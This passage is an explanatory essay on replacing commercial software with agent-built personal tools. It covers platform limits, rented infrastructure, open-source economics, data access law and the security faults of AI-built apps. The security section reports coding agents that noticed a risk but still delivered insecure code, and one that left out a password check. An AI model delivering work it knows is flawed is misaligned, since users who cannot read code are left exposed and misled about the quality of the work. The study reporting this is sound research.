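Lloyd's clone of Google Sheets also took days and fell short of the original, which suggests that the Craft suite's difficulty is a general one. An agent can quickly copy what is visible in a program, such as its menus, panels and documented functions. Much of what makes people trust the original is not visible, such as how it handles a fifteen-year-old file with unusual layers or a printer that needs its colours described in a particular way. An agent may fix one of these cases in minutes, but somebody has to run into it first, and that takes users and time. The 2,075 people who filed reports on the Craft suite were finding such cases, as Adobe's customers have been doing for decades.

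A tool for one shop has far fewer such cases to find. It never has to open a stranger's file or please a professional retoucher, and testing it on thirty well-chosen photographs might reveal most of its faults in an afternoon. So I think the Craft suite is a poor guide to whether small replacements will work. How quickly the suite was built is weak evidence of how soon a shop can rely on its own tool, and there is no reason to expect the shop to fail because the suite is unfinished.

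As with the suite, an afternoon of testing can't show whether the shop's program is a viable replacement. Malo and colleagues count a tool as viable only if it meets the customer's standard at an acceptable total cost over the whole period of intended use. Next spring's stock may include something shiny that the program has never handled, and the code around it will change too. The cheapest way to check is probably to run the program alongside the editor for another month or two and count how many pictures still need fixing by hand before cancelling the editor.

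## The layers a self-built tool still depends on

The coding agent made none of the layers underneath the shop's picture tool, whether the tool is a program on the owner's computer or a web page for the staff. The sceptics' first reply is that a program can do nothing without these layers, and that each takes specialists to build and run, so no person, and hardly any company, could do it for all of them. They conclude that a self-built tool replaces only the top of the stack, so people will go on depending on software that others make, and apps will survive.

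The first three steps are hard to dispute. Kellogg, in *Agents are Systems Software*, describes databases and web browsers as software that everyone builds on and no one wants to own. He recalls that every company once thought it needed its own database engine, that universities and start-ups made their own browsers, and that most software of that period was shaky. A few shared engines won because customers could adapt them with a language, such as SQL for databases, without changing the engine. The fourth step is weaker, because most people who talk about cancelling their apps don't mean databases and browsers.

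### Keeping your own program on your own phone

The company that makes a phone's operating system also decides which programs may run on it. An iPhone owner with a free Apple account can build a program in Xcode, Apple's programming software for the Mac, and install it on their own phone. The program comes with a provisioning profile, a file that sets where it may run and until when. David Sparks explains in MacSparky's *The Case for a Personal Apple Developer Tier* that the free profile expires after seven days, so the owner has to rebuild and reinstall the program to keep using it. Apple also allows only three such apps on each device. To avoid these limits, the owner has to join the Apple Developer Program for $99 a year, the same membership that Apple sells to companies with millions of customers.

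Paying doesn't make the app permanent. In *Prolonged code signing for free*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a student had to hand in a phone with an app on it and feared the app would expire before anyone marked it. An Apple support engineer confirmed that apps signed for free expire after a week and said that one built under a paid team would run for roughly a year. In another thread, *Deploying a personal app*, someone asked how to stop an app they had written for their own iPhone from failing at every yearly renewal. The reply said they couldn't, because only apps from the App Store run "forever".

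Other routes have their own limits. A build on TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions, works for up to 90 days. Apps on the App Store have no expiry date, but Apple's *App Review Guidelines* advise against using the store for an app meant only for family and friends, and recommend Xcode or a form of direct distribution open to paying members. Developers in the European Union and Japan can use other marketplaces, though Apple still checks the apps. The guidelines also mention the open internet, where a web page needs no permission from Apple but somebody has to host it.

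Sparks teaches a course on AI assistants, and most of the people in its weekly meetups who build apps never intend to publish them. One made a photo viewer for his elderly father with no delete button, so that his father can't delete photos by accident. If the father has an iPhone and the son has a free Apple developer account, the son would have to reinstall the viewer every week. Sparks wants Apple to offer a personal membership, perhaps for $20 a year, that permanently signs an app for its owner's devices and a few others. He points out that Apple already has the means to do this, since companies have put private apps on employees' phones for years.

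Android is more open, although Google is tightening its rules. Google says its AI Studio can build a whole Android app from a prompt in minutes, and the user can then install it on their own phone. To deter malware, Google's *Android developer verification* programme requires developers to confirm who they are. It took effect on 30 September 2026 for people installing from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google plans to extend it worldwide in 2027. Hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing identification or paying a fee, and Google has left installation by cable unchanged. To install an unverified developer's app, users have to complete a one-time series of steps that begins with switching to developer mode, according to Engadget's *Android will hide some app sideloading behind a new one-time security process*.

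### Apple and the apps that make apps

An iPhone owner without a Mac might prefer to build on the phone itself, with an app such as Replit, Vibecode or Anything. Apple was in dispute with all three in early 2026.

Apple relied on guideline 2.5.2, which requires an app to be self-contained and bars it from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. The rule is sensible because Apple reviews each app before it reaches the store, and an app that changes itself afterwards is no longer the app Apple reviewed. But an app builder has to produce and run new code after review to work. Apple told MacRumors that it has no rules specifically against vibe coding (*Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, 2026).

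The vibe coding app Anything came to the iPhone in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates in December. Its developers say Apple rejected all four technical fixes they tried, according to 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*. Apple blocked an update that would have opened the user's new app in a web browser instead of inside Anything, and removed Anything from the store on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). A week earlier, The Information had reported that Apple expected to approve Replit if it made much the same change.

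Anything, an app-building service, returned to the App Store on 3 April and disappeared again within days. Gadget Hacks, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apple had told the company it couldn't market itself as an app maker, an objection that has little to do with how code runs. The developers moved the service to text messages. A user texts a description, and Anything builds the app on its own computers.

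Replit's app went four months without an update and slipped from first to third among free developer tools on the App Store. In May, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had "worked things out with Apple". In *iPhone vibe coding app ships first update in four months*, Hall (2026) found it unclear what either side had changed.

Tsai (2026), in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, asks why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps had been breaking a long-standing rule all along. He also cites a report that v0, a similar builder from Vercel, escaped the limits, and that the dispute was mostly about competition and revenue, since Apple earns nothing from programs that never pass through its store. Apple's motive is hard to establish from outside. Its safety reason is real but would also apply to v0.

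The dispute made building less convenient but didn't stop it. According to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding apps victory lap cut very short by the App Store*, the restrictions don't affect apps that people vibe-code on a Mac and submit in the usual way. Hosted builders also still work in the phone's browser. Apple and Google offer their own building tools, in forms they control. Apple's is the AI-written Safari extension. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* presents Create My Widget, which turns a request into a small home-screen panel, such as one that shows a cyclist only wind speed and rain.

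### The rented services

A program that several people share, or that one person uses on several devices, usually needs hosting and a database, and often a login. Suppose a couple has an agent build them a shared to-do list as a web page. They would rent or borrow hosting, a database and a login system, and would need payment processing only if they charged other people to use it.

| Layer | Who controls it | Usual cost for a small tool | What can go wrong |
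|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A cloud company | Often free at first, then from a few dollars a month | Outages, price rises, the end of a free plan |
| Database | An open-source project or a software company writes it, and a host usually runs it | The software is often free, and storage is part of the hosting bill | The host suspends or loses the data |
| Login | Google, Apple or a specialist service | Usually free for a handful of users | A closed account locks its owner out |
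| Payments | A processor such as Stripe, with banks and card networks behind it | A share of each payment | The processor raises its fee or closes the account |

Free plans are a particular risk for personal tools because the host earns nothing from such plans. Heroku, a hosting service many hobbyists used, ended its free plans in November 2022, and users on those plans had to pay, move their programs or lose them.

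Some tools avoid this group of layers entirely. VelvetShark's *Why personal iPhone apps are finally worth building* describes One Move, an app in which the owner records a single declaration for the next day. It has no server. An entry was still there after the owner closed and reopened the app, which also worked in airplane mode. Scheinfeldt's swim log could work like this if he only ever used one phone, but if he lost the phone, he would lose the whole record unless he kept a copy elsewhere.

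### Why owners borrow the lower layers

In his essay *What you can't vibe code*, the programmer Yevgeniy Brikman gives a reason why owners shouldn't build these layers even if an agent offers to. He writes that mistakes in data storage, finance and security are exceptionally damaging. For an earlier book, he talked to early engineers at Google, Facebook, Stripe and other companies. Their coding habits varied widely, but all of them invested heavily in quality and testing in those three areas.

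Brikman holds that software becomes trustworthy there only through years of use. He compares it to an iceberg. An agent can write the visible tenth, the interface and basic functions, but the rest consists of security patches, design choices and hidden cases like those the Craft suite's users were reporting. He cites the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in 2001 that good software takes ten years, and adds the ages of things we rely on. Visa dates from 1958, the encryption method RSA from 1977, Oracle's database from 1979 and PostgreSQL from 1989.

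These dates show that trusted software is old, but not that it had to be old to earn trust. AES, which is on Brikman's own list, is a counterexample. This cipher protects much of the world's internet traffic, and it became a US government standard in 2001, about three years after its designers entered it in a public competition. In that time, many of the world's best cryptographers tried to break it. Software becomes trustworthy by surviving many awkward cases, and concentrated effort can supply some of them faster than ordinary use.

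Coding agents are well suited to part of that effort. An agent can simulate ten thousand power cuts overnight, each while a database is saving a record, and check what data survives. If a requirement can be written as an exact rule, such as "no payment is ever recorded twice", the agent can also try to prove that the software follows it, and a computer can check the proof. Brikman says that no AI model could fit ten years of maturity into a day, but much of that time went to testing that nobody had the staff to do sooner.

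Agents are less help with cases nobody has thought of. For example, a disk may report that it has saved a record when it hasn't. Fraud is harder still, because thieves look for whatever the defences miss, and a payment company learns their tricks from far more transactions than any single owner will see. METR's automatically scored tasks are a poor guide to how well agents handle such problems.

The lower layers would probably stay shared even if agents could rebuild them perfectly, because many of them are free. An agent could study PostgreSQL's source code and tests and write a small database that avoids many of the same mistakes, but the couple with the to-do list would save no money by using it. They would save money by replacing a subscription app that costs ten dollars a month.

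So Brikman's argument is sound for the layers he has in mind, but weaker for the apps built on them. If the couple's to-do list keeps its tasks in PostgreSQL, it benefits from decades of work on preventing data loss. The app still needs sensible rules about who may delete a shared list, though, and the agent might set the database up badly. Brikman recommends vibe coding for internal tools and hobby projects. For the parts where an error could lose money or data, he recommends mature software, most of it open source or SaaS.

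### Free libraries and the people who write them

An open-source library is code published for anyone to use and change. An ordinary web page may use hundreds of them, because each library uses others. The owner of a self-built tool can use these libraries for free, but their maintainers have no obligations to the owner. In March 2016 a programmer withdrew his packages from a public collection after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines long and only added spaces or other characters to the front of text. Software projects around the world could not be built until the collection's managers restored it a few hours later.

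An agent could write those 11 lines in seconds, so AI may reduce dependence on the smallest libraries. For larger ones, such as the shop's edge-finder, the agent will normally use an existing library. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren et al., 2026) argues that this reliance could undermine the supply of such libraries.

Their economic model starts with how the maintainers of open-source software benefit from giving it away. Someone who uses a library directly reads its documentation, learns who wrote it and may report a fault. That attention can lead to paid work, sales of a premium version or appreciation. In the model, people choose whether to use a library directly or through an AI agent. The agent makes the library easier to use, but the person may never visit the maintainer's website or learn the library's name.

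AI makes software easier to write, which should lead to more libraries. But it also diverts users away from direct contact with maintainers, so each use earns the maintainer less. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Some invented figures show how losing direct users can make a library not worth publishing, even when agents make it cheaper to write. A maintainer needs 100 hours to write a charting library and values an hour at $40, so it costs $4,000. It has 1,000 direct users, and one in a hundred buys a $500 support contract. That brings in $5,000, so publishing is worthwhile. Now an agent cuts the work to 60 hours, or $2,400. If 400 of the users switch to agents and never see the offer, the other 600 buy six contracts for $3,000, and publishing still pays. If 700 switch, the remaining 300 bring in only $1,500, and the next maintainer in this position doesn't publish. This can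 happen even if the library is used as much as before or more, because use through agents brings in no money.

The main result is that wider vibe coding reduces the supply of open-source software and leaves people worse off overall, even though building software has become cheaper. This result holds when maintainers depend mostly on direct attention from users. The crucial assumption is that people readily switch to agents as AI improves, so attention falls faster than costs.

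The result is a model's prediction, and the assumption about income doesn't fit every project. Companies employ people to work on some of the most important open-source software because their own products need it, and those maintainers don't depend on visitors to a documentation page. AI-written code also doesn't always discourage people from taking part. Many outsiders sent reports to the Craft suite, but they could see the programs they were using, whereas people can't see a library inside their to-do list. The model is most convincing for small and medium-sized projects that one person maintains in the hope of being noticed. The effect would be weaker if AI companies, which benefit from the libraries, paid the maintainers.

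If the model is right, the damage will reach owners slowly. The copy of the edge-finder on the shop's computer will still be there after its maintainer gives up, but nobody will update it to read the next phone's picture format, and next year's agent will have fewer good libraries to choose from.

### The company behind the agent

A person who builds their own tool also depends on the AI model that writes the code, a layer that a subscriber to a to-do app never has to think about. A few large companies control the best models, set their prices, and decide who may use them.

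Dash (2025) has spent much of his career helping people make software, and he uses AI to write code himself. In *Vibe Coding*, he worries that programmers are coming to rely on the big companies' assistants without considering the long-term consequences. He asks how anyone will introduce a new programming language if people treat AI models as the standard way to write code and the models weren't trained on that language. He also doubts that these companies would help anyone build something that threatened them. He gives no example of a refusal, but leading AI companies' terms have barred customers from using their services to develop competing models, a restriction that doesn't affect personal tools such as a swim log.

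An owner is more likely to be affected by an ordinary commercial decision. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with a few days' notice. Windsurf was a coding tool that OpenAI was then expected to buy. Many of its customers had to switch to another model or find another way to access Claude.

This dependence matters more if the tool needs the model to run, not only to be built. The shop's picture tool needs the model only for building and later changes, so it would go on cropping mug photos if the AI company doubled its price. MenuGen sent every photograph to an AI model, so it would have stopped working or cost more to run as soon as its supplier changed the terms. An owner can ask the agent at the planning stage to build a tool that runs without calling a model, which is possible for many small jobs.

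Changing supplier is also easier at this layer than at most others. The code is ordinary text, so an owner who has the files can give them to a rival company's agent and ask it to continue the work. Switching may be harder for an owner who used a hosted app builder, because the vendor also runs the program and stores its data.

Few owners could avoid these dependencies by building their own agent. Kellogg built one, with its own set of files and smaller agents working under it. It worked, but it took so much code, none of it specific to his company's business, that he decided he didn't want to own it. He would rather customise a ready-made agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, as companies do with databases. He puts agents in the same class of software as databases and browsers, and thinks a company that wants 500 of them should write 500 sets of instructions.

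### Vendors rent their layers too

Depending on other people's layers doesn't make a self-built tool unworkable, since commercial apps depend on them too. The to-do app's vendor rents or borrows most of its stack, and its iPhone app has to pass Apple's review. Customers could therefore cancel every subscription and build all their own tools, even though those tools would still need rented hosting and a borrowed database.

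App vendors have an advantage because they pay people to respond when a layer changes. If a host raises prices or a library breaks, a vendor's engineers deal with it once for all customers, while each self-builder must do so separately. This shared upkeep is a better defence of apps than the fact that self-built tools depend on other layers.

Money saved on apps can go to the companies that supply these layers. If a person cancels three apps that cost $120 a year each, they save $360. But if they pay Apple $99 a year to keep the replacements on their phone and an AI company $20 a month for the agent, they spend $339 a year. They are only $21 better off, while Apple and the AI company gain most of what the three app vendors lose. Replacing six apps would save $720 for the same $339, because one membership and one agent cover them all.

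Many of the most successful self-built tools leave the existing apps in place. In May 2026, David Pierce, a journalist at The Verge, wrote that the apps he built as replacements had failed, but that he had built a single screen over four existing apps in an afternoon, and it worked. A replacement has to do everything the old app did beneath its interface, whereas Pierce's screen left that work to the four apps.

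*Software for One* (Meiklejohn, 2026) similarly describes two iPhone apps, each usable after about five hours. Meiklejohn has coeliac disease and travels to concerts, and he wanted to know which nearby restaurants had good reviews for gluten-free food and would deliver to his hotel. His app, Divided Rye, matches each reviewed restaurant to the same branch on DoorDash or Uber Eats. Early versions sometimes found no restaurants or missed chains he knew, and he had to rework how the app looked up delivery links. His second app shows what is playing on the Criterion Channel's continuous film stream and keeps a history of what he has missed.

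Neither app would be useful without the review site, the delivery companies or the film channel. Meiklejohn says he would still pay for useful services and well-maintained apps. He also had advantages most owners lack, since he has worked on distributed systems and had already built a social network whose infrastructure Divided Rye uses.

In cases like these, the vendors lose some of their users' attention, but the tools still depend on them. The lost attention matters more to a company that sells advertising or relies on people seeing its new features than to one that charges a subscription for the data or the service. The tool's owner also faces a risk unrelated to databases or phones, because a vendor can change what other programs may read. Any of the four vendors that Pierce's screen relies on could break it this way.

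## Getting data out of existing apps

Suppose a company of forty people wants to do what Lloyd's did and stop using the screens of its hiring platform. A coding agent could make new screens in an afternoon, but they would have no data. The recruiters need the records of perhaps 4,000 past candidates, with their CVs, interview notes and outcomes. They also need a live connection to the platform, because it keeps receiving new applications from job boards. Scheinfeldt could build his swim log easily because he types in every workout himself. The recruiters can't enter all their data by hand, so whether their tool works at all depends partly on the vendor.

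### Four ways to get the data

Most business apps have an export button, which typically produces a table, with a row for each candidate in the case of a recruiting app. An agent can load the table into a new database in minutes, but the table often leaves things out. It may show that a candidate got no further than the final interview but omit the interviewers' comments or the attached CV. Recruiters should compare a few dozen records with the originals before they rely on the copy. The export is also out of date as soon as the next application arrives, so it suits people who are leaving an app better than people who want to keep it underneath their own tool.

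For a live connection, the tool can use the platform's API. It sends a request with a secret key, receives perhaps a hundred candidates, and repeats this until it has all 4,000. After that it can check for changes every few minutes. The vendor decides which data the API provides, which subscription plans include it and how many requests a customer may make per minute (the rate limit), and it can usually change these decisions later. API terms from Slack (2022), a workplace messaging service, which have since been replaced, let the company end access without notice or a reason and change the API in ways that broke existing programs. They also capped Slack's liability at $100 and barred anyone from using the API to replicate or compete with Slack.

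A connector is a version of an API that the vendor has packaged for AI agents, usually with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The vendor publishes a list of actions, such as "find candidates" or "add a note", with a description of each, and the agent picks the ones it needs. A recruiter can then ask an assistant which engineers applied in March without anyone writing a program. Connectors suit questions better than bulk copying, because an AI model has to read whatever comes back, and reading 4,000 CVs this way would be slow and expensive. The agent is also limited to the actions on the vendor's list.

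If an app has no export or API, an agent can log in as the user, read screenshots, click and type. At a minute per record, copying 4,000 records would take about 67 hours, while an API might need 40 requests. The agent may misread a page, and a redesign that a person would hardly notice can stop it. But a vendor can't easily block the agent without inconveniencing its human users, so some vendors have turned to contracts and lawsuits.

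### New limits and fees

Slack changed its API and its terms on 29 May 2025. Its limits on reading messages depend on who made the app, according to *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025). New installations of commercial apps that Slack has not reviewed for its Marketplace, its catalogue of add-ons, can make one request a minute and get at most 15 messages back. Apps that a customer builds for its own use can still make more than 50 requests a minute and get up to 1,000 messages each time.

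If a company has a million messages, a commercial app outside the Marketplace would need at least 46 days to copy them, while the company's own program could do it in about 20 minutes. Both would take longer in practice, because a program has to request each channel separately.

Slack's new terms also bar bulk exports of messages, lasting copies or indexes, and the use of the data in large language models. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports these limits and notes that many customers had relied on outside apps that kept such copies. Glean, which sells AI search across a company's apps, was among those affected, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025).

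Slack says it has these rules because unvetted programs could extract large amounts of sensitive conversation, and because bulk copies undermine controls such as private channel membership. It offers a search API that answers queries without storing the messages, though Slack (2025) still described the API's release as limited in October. The security concern is real, but Salesforce also benefits commercially from the rules because it sells AI products that compete with Glean's.

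Slack reduced the speed at which rival vendors' programs can read data and left it unchanged for customers' own programs. A customer who wants AI search over its messages may now find it easier to build the tool than to buy one from an outside company. But the new terms apply to all development with Slack's APIs, so the customer should check them before keeping a permanent archive.

Other companies have begun to charge for data. In July 2025 the bank JPMorgan Chase told the firms that link apps to its customers' accounts that they would have to pay for the data, which had been free. In September one of the largest, Plaid, agreed to pay. The fee isn't aimed at AI, but a home-made spending tracker usually gets its transactions through a firm like Plaid, which may pass the cost on.

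### Agents that act inside a user's account

A household that wants its Amazon purchases in its own budget tool could have an agent log in and read the order pages. Amazon has been fighting in court over whether outside agents may enter its customers' accounts, though that dispute is about shopping rather than retrieving data.

Perplexity is an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case went on. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cancelled that order.

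The decision depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The browser on the user's own machine fetches the Amazon page, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that "access" means entering a computer system, that the law applies to a person who does so, and that the Assistant is only a tool. On these facts, the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. He added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using such a tool, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

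The ruling may not cover every owner's tool. The court was judging whether Amazon was likely to win, not settling the case, and Smith limited the ruling to the technology as the parties had described it. In 2016 the same court had ruled against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page, because it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The law firm Cooley points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that Power's own systems sent those messages without going through the user's computer. A budget tool that opens Amazon on the owner's laptop therefore looks safer than one that logs in from a rented server, though no court has ruled on a tool that someone built for themselves.

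The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told its users that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also filed a revised complaint against Perplexity, and that both moves rely on contract law.

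Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Overall, the household probably isn't hacking if it uses an agent to read its own order history, at least in the western United States, but Amazon might still block the agent for breaking its terms.

### What European law requires

Customers in the European Union have a right to take their data with them when they leave a software vendor. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers software as a service as well as raw computing power, and it binds vendors outside the EU that have customers there, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper (*Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*). A customer can move to another vendor or to its own systems, so the law also helps customers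 who build their own tools. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes exceptions for trial services and for services whose main features the vendor custom-built for one customer.

Article 25, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lets a vendor demand at most two months' notice. The vendor then has 30 days to complete the move and must keep the service running during that time. The customer gets at least another 30 days to collect the data before the vendor erases it. If the hiring company gave notice on 1 February 2027, the move would start by 1 April and finish by 1 May, and the recruiters could still retrieve records until at least 31 May. A vendor that can't meet the 30-day limit for technical reasons has to justify the delay and can take up to seven months.

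The vendor must hand over what the customer put in and what the service produced from it, including metadata such as dates and authors, but can keep its trade secrets. The recruiters would get the CVs, the notes and probably the platform's candidate scores, but not the formula behind the scores. The vendor must provide the data in a machine-readable format, but the customer has to load it into the new system. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks a SaaS vendor needn't make the data work there. Coding agents are good at converting one table into another, so this right is more useful now than it would have been when the EU passed the law in 2023.

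Under the EU Data Act, vendors can still charge customers for the direct costs of switching, but from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for switching at all. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers will still face ordinary service fees, their own migration costs, and charges for moving data between two services used side by side. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* adds that vendors may still set fixed terms and charge "proportionate" fees for ending a contract early, and that the law gives no further guidance on what "proportionate" means.

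These rules help customers who are leaving much more than those who, like Lloyd's company, want to keep their hiring platform and read it through new screens every day. The rules' scope is also disputed. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025), from a start-up lobby, argues that SaaS companies sell software and shouldn't count as cloud providers, whereas DLA Piper expects most of them to have to comply. The law may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the Data Act and privacy rules. Member states agreed their position in October 2026 but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

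Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has let individuals in the EU ask a company for a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave it. Americans depend much more on what a vendor chooses to offer.

### Does locking data away only buy time?

Lloyd expected SaaS companies to make data harder to extract or to push customers towards their own agents, because he sees data becoming the only thing many of them can defend. He thinks this may give them more time without changing where the industry is going. He also considers connectors temporary, needed only while data sits in separate apps. His company, Warp, keeps its data in simple files and databases that its agents can read directly.

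Slack's and Amazon's conduct fits the first half of the forecast. The marketing technology newsletter chiefmartec offers some early evidence for the second half. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, left meetings with corporate technology chiefs convinced that they will "kick out" vendors that make it hard for outside agents to work with their software. Ravi Dodda, who runs the marketing platform MoEngage, reported that usage rose significantly after he opened it to agents through MCP. Both men sell software that they want agents to use, so they have reasons to favor this view, but if Dodda is right, a vendor can gain by opening its software to agents.

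The same newsletter has an example that counters Lloyd's view. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had been paying for Salesforce and barely using it. Then his team started using many AI agents, which needed one place to find and update customer records. He now calls Salesforce the most important software his company runs. If ten agents each kept their own customer list, the lists would soon differ, and somebody would have to work out which was right.

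Lemkin's agents need a shared record, but a company could keep it in its own database, as Warp does, rather than with a vendor. That is easier for a young software company than for a manufacturer with twenty years of orders in Salesforce and four hundred staff who would all have to move on the same day. For companies between those two, the choice depends mostly on cost, including the cost of leaving.

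Audits are a stronger reason to stay with a vendor. A payroll auditor wants to see who changed a salary, when, and who approved it, and to know that nobody could have edited that history afterwards. A vendor can give thousands of customers the same independent certificate. A company with its own database can keep an equally good log, but it has to prove to the auditor that its own administrators can't alter it.

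Some of the data is also about other people. A Slack message may come from a private channel with six members, and a CV comes from an applicant who may never have heard of the recruiters' new tool. If someone leaves the channel, Slack stops showing it to them, but a tool that uses a copy made last month may still show it. If a candidate asks the company to delete their file, the recruiters have to delete it from the copy as well. A live connection avoids much of this trouble because the vendor's system checks permissions at each request. Connectors may therefore last longer than Lloyd expects, even if vendors stop trying to lock customers in.

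His hiring platform would be a good test. If Warp lets the contract lapse, it will presumably also lose the API that its own interface relies on. The company would then have to export the history, find another way to receive applications, and look after several years of applicants' CVs itself.

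## Testing and securing the tool

If the hiring company goes ahead, its recruiters will look after the CVs and interview notes of about 4,000 people in a program whose code nobody at the company has read. They can still catch many faults by using it, such as a search that misses someone they remember interviewing. A missing access check is much harder to notice, because the screens look the same to the recruiters whether or not a stranger can open them too.

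### One laptop or the open internet

The danger depends mostly on where the tool runs. If the shop's picture tool is a program on the owner's computer, it takes no requests from outside. A stranger would have to break into the computer first, and could then read all the owner's other files, so the tool adds very little risk. It has one user, so it can't show one person's records to another. The computer could still be stolen, a library the tool uses could contain malicious code, or the agent could delete the wrong folder. Encrypting the disk and keeping a backup somewhere else limit most of that damage.

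Anyone can request a web page, and automated programs constantly try new addresses, so having few people know about a page does little to protect it. The page can work perfectly for its intended users even when the login, the rules about who may see each record or the host's settings are wrong.

Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, sort tools into three tiers on similar grounds. One of their own tools, which counts the weeks between a patient's eye injections, took less than fifteen minutes to build. Only its maker uses it and it holds no patient data, so the maker's own testing is enough. For a department's scheduling tool, they want a second person to review the logic, a named person to maintain it, and the IT team to know about it. If a tool handles identifiable data, is used by patients, or could influence treatment, they want a formal review before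 anyone relies on it, and they strongly recommend a professional developer. Sharing a program can move it up a tier even if its code doesn't change. By these medical standards, the recruiters' tool would belong in the strictest tier.

### How often AI-built apps have security faults

The most careful measurement comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source programs made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 that were live web apps. Four AI audits examined each app's code, another agent checked whether each suspected fault was real, and two of the researchers reviewed the faults that passed this check. This reduced 11,150 reports to 1,186 confirmed faults.

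Of the 200 apps, 182 (91 per cent) had at least one fault, and about two-thirds of all the faults were critical or high-severity. The most common type was broken access control, where the program fails to check whether someone may see or change a record. It appeared in 64 per cent of the apps. Apps of up to 5,000 lines averaged about two faults and those above 20,000 lines about twelve, so a small tool is safer but can still have faults. But the sample had only 15 apps in the smallest group.

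More than half of the faults broke a security rule that the user's request never mentioned, such as the rule that the server must check permissions. An owner who can't read code is unlikely to know that such a rule exists. In one app, the agent had put off writing the password check and never wrote it.

The study doesn't show that AI writes less secure apps than programmers do, because Deng and colleagues didn't audit human-written apps in the same way. They also looked only at apps with public code, and a company's private tools may differ.

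A larger scan, Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), gave a similar headline figure for live sites that use Supabase, a popular database service. The company sells security products, and just over half of its 6,185 findings were low severity or informational. The more useful result is that 173 of the sites, or 16 per cent, had a critical fault.

An app can have a serious fault but hold no data worth stealing. The security firm Red Access looked for exposed data rather than faults, and found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3 per cent, contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access also found a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and a couple's holiday plans.

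Many of these leaks involved no break-in. Some of the platforms made apps public by default. Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that people are supposed to be able to open public apps, and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate the rest.

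Deng and colleagues also tested ways to prevent such faults. They took 70 of the faults, restored each project to its state just before the fault appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight set-ups. The fault came back in 25.8 per cent of the 1,680 runs.

| Set-up | Runs in which the fault came back |
|---|---|
| Short, plain request to a mid-range model | 25.7% |
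| Same, plus a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, with a security checklist installed in the agent | 11.9% |
| Same, plus a request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

An agent had already got each of the 70 cases wrong once, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. But the comparison between set-ups is useful to an owner. Adding a few words to ask for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Switching from the mid-range model to the strongest one made no real difference. Detailed technical instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. Someone who copies such instructions from the internet without understanding them may end up with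 a worse tool.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the fault came back, the agent had mentioned the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment attached. The owner should read the agent's closing message before approving the work, and ask the agent to fix anything it warns about.

### What went wrong at Lovable and Replit

In 2025 an official vulnerability record described a fault in the databases behind websites that Lovable had generated, and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The fault affected more than 170 apps, according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) by Superblocks, a company with a competing product. A shared database needs rules about which user may read each row, so that customers see only their own orders, for example. In these apps the rules were missing or too weak, so people who hadn't logged in could read other users' data.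 An owner clicking through the app might not have noticed, because the screen can show each customer the right orders even when the database is unprotected. Somebody therefore has to test the database rules directly.

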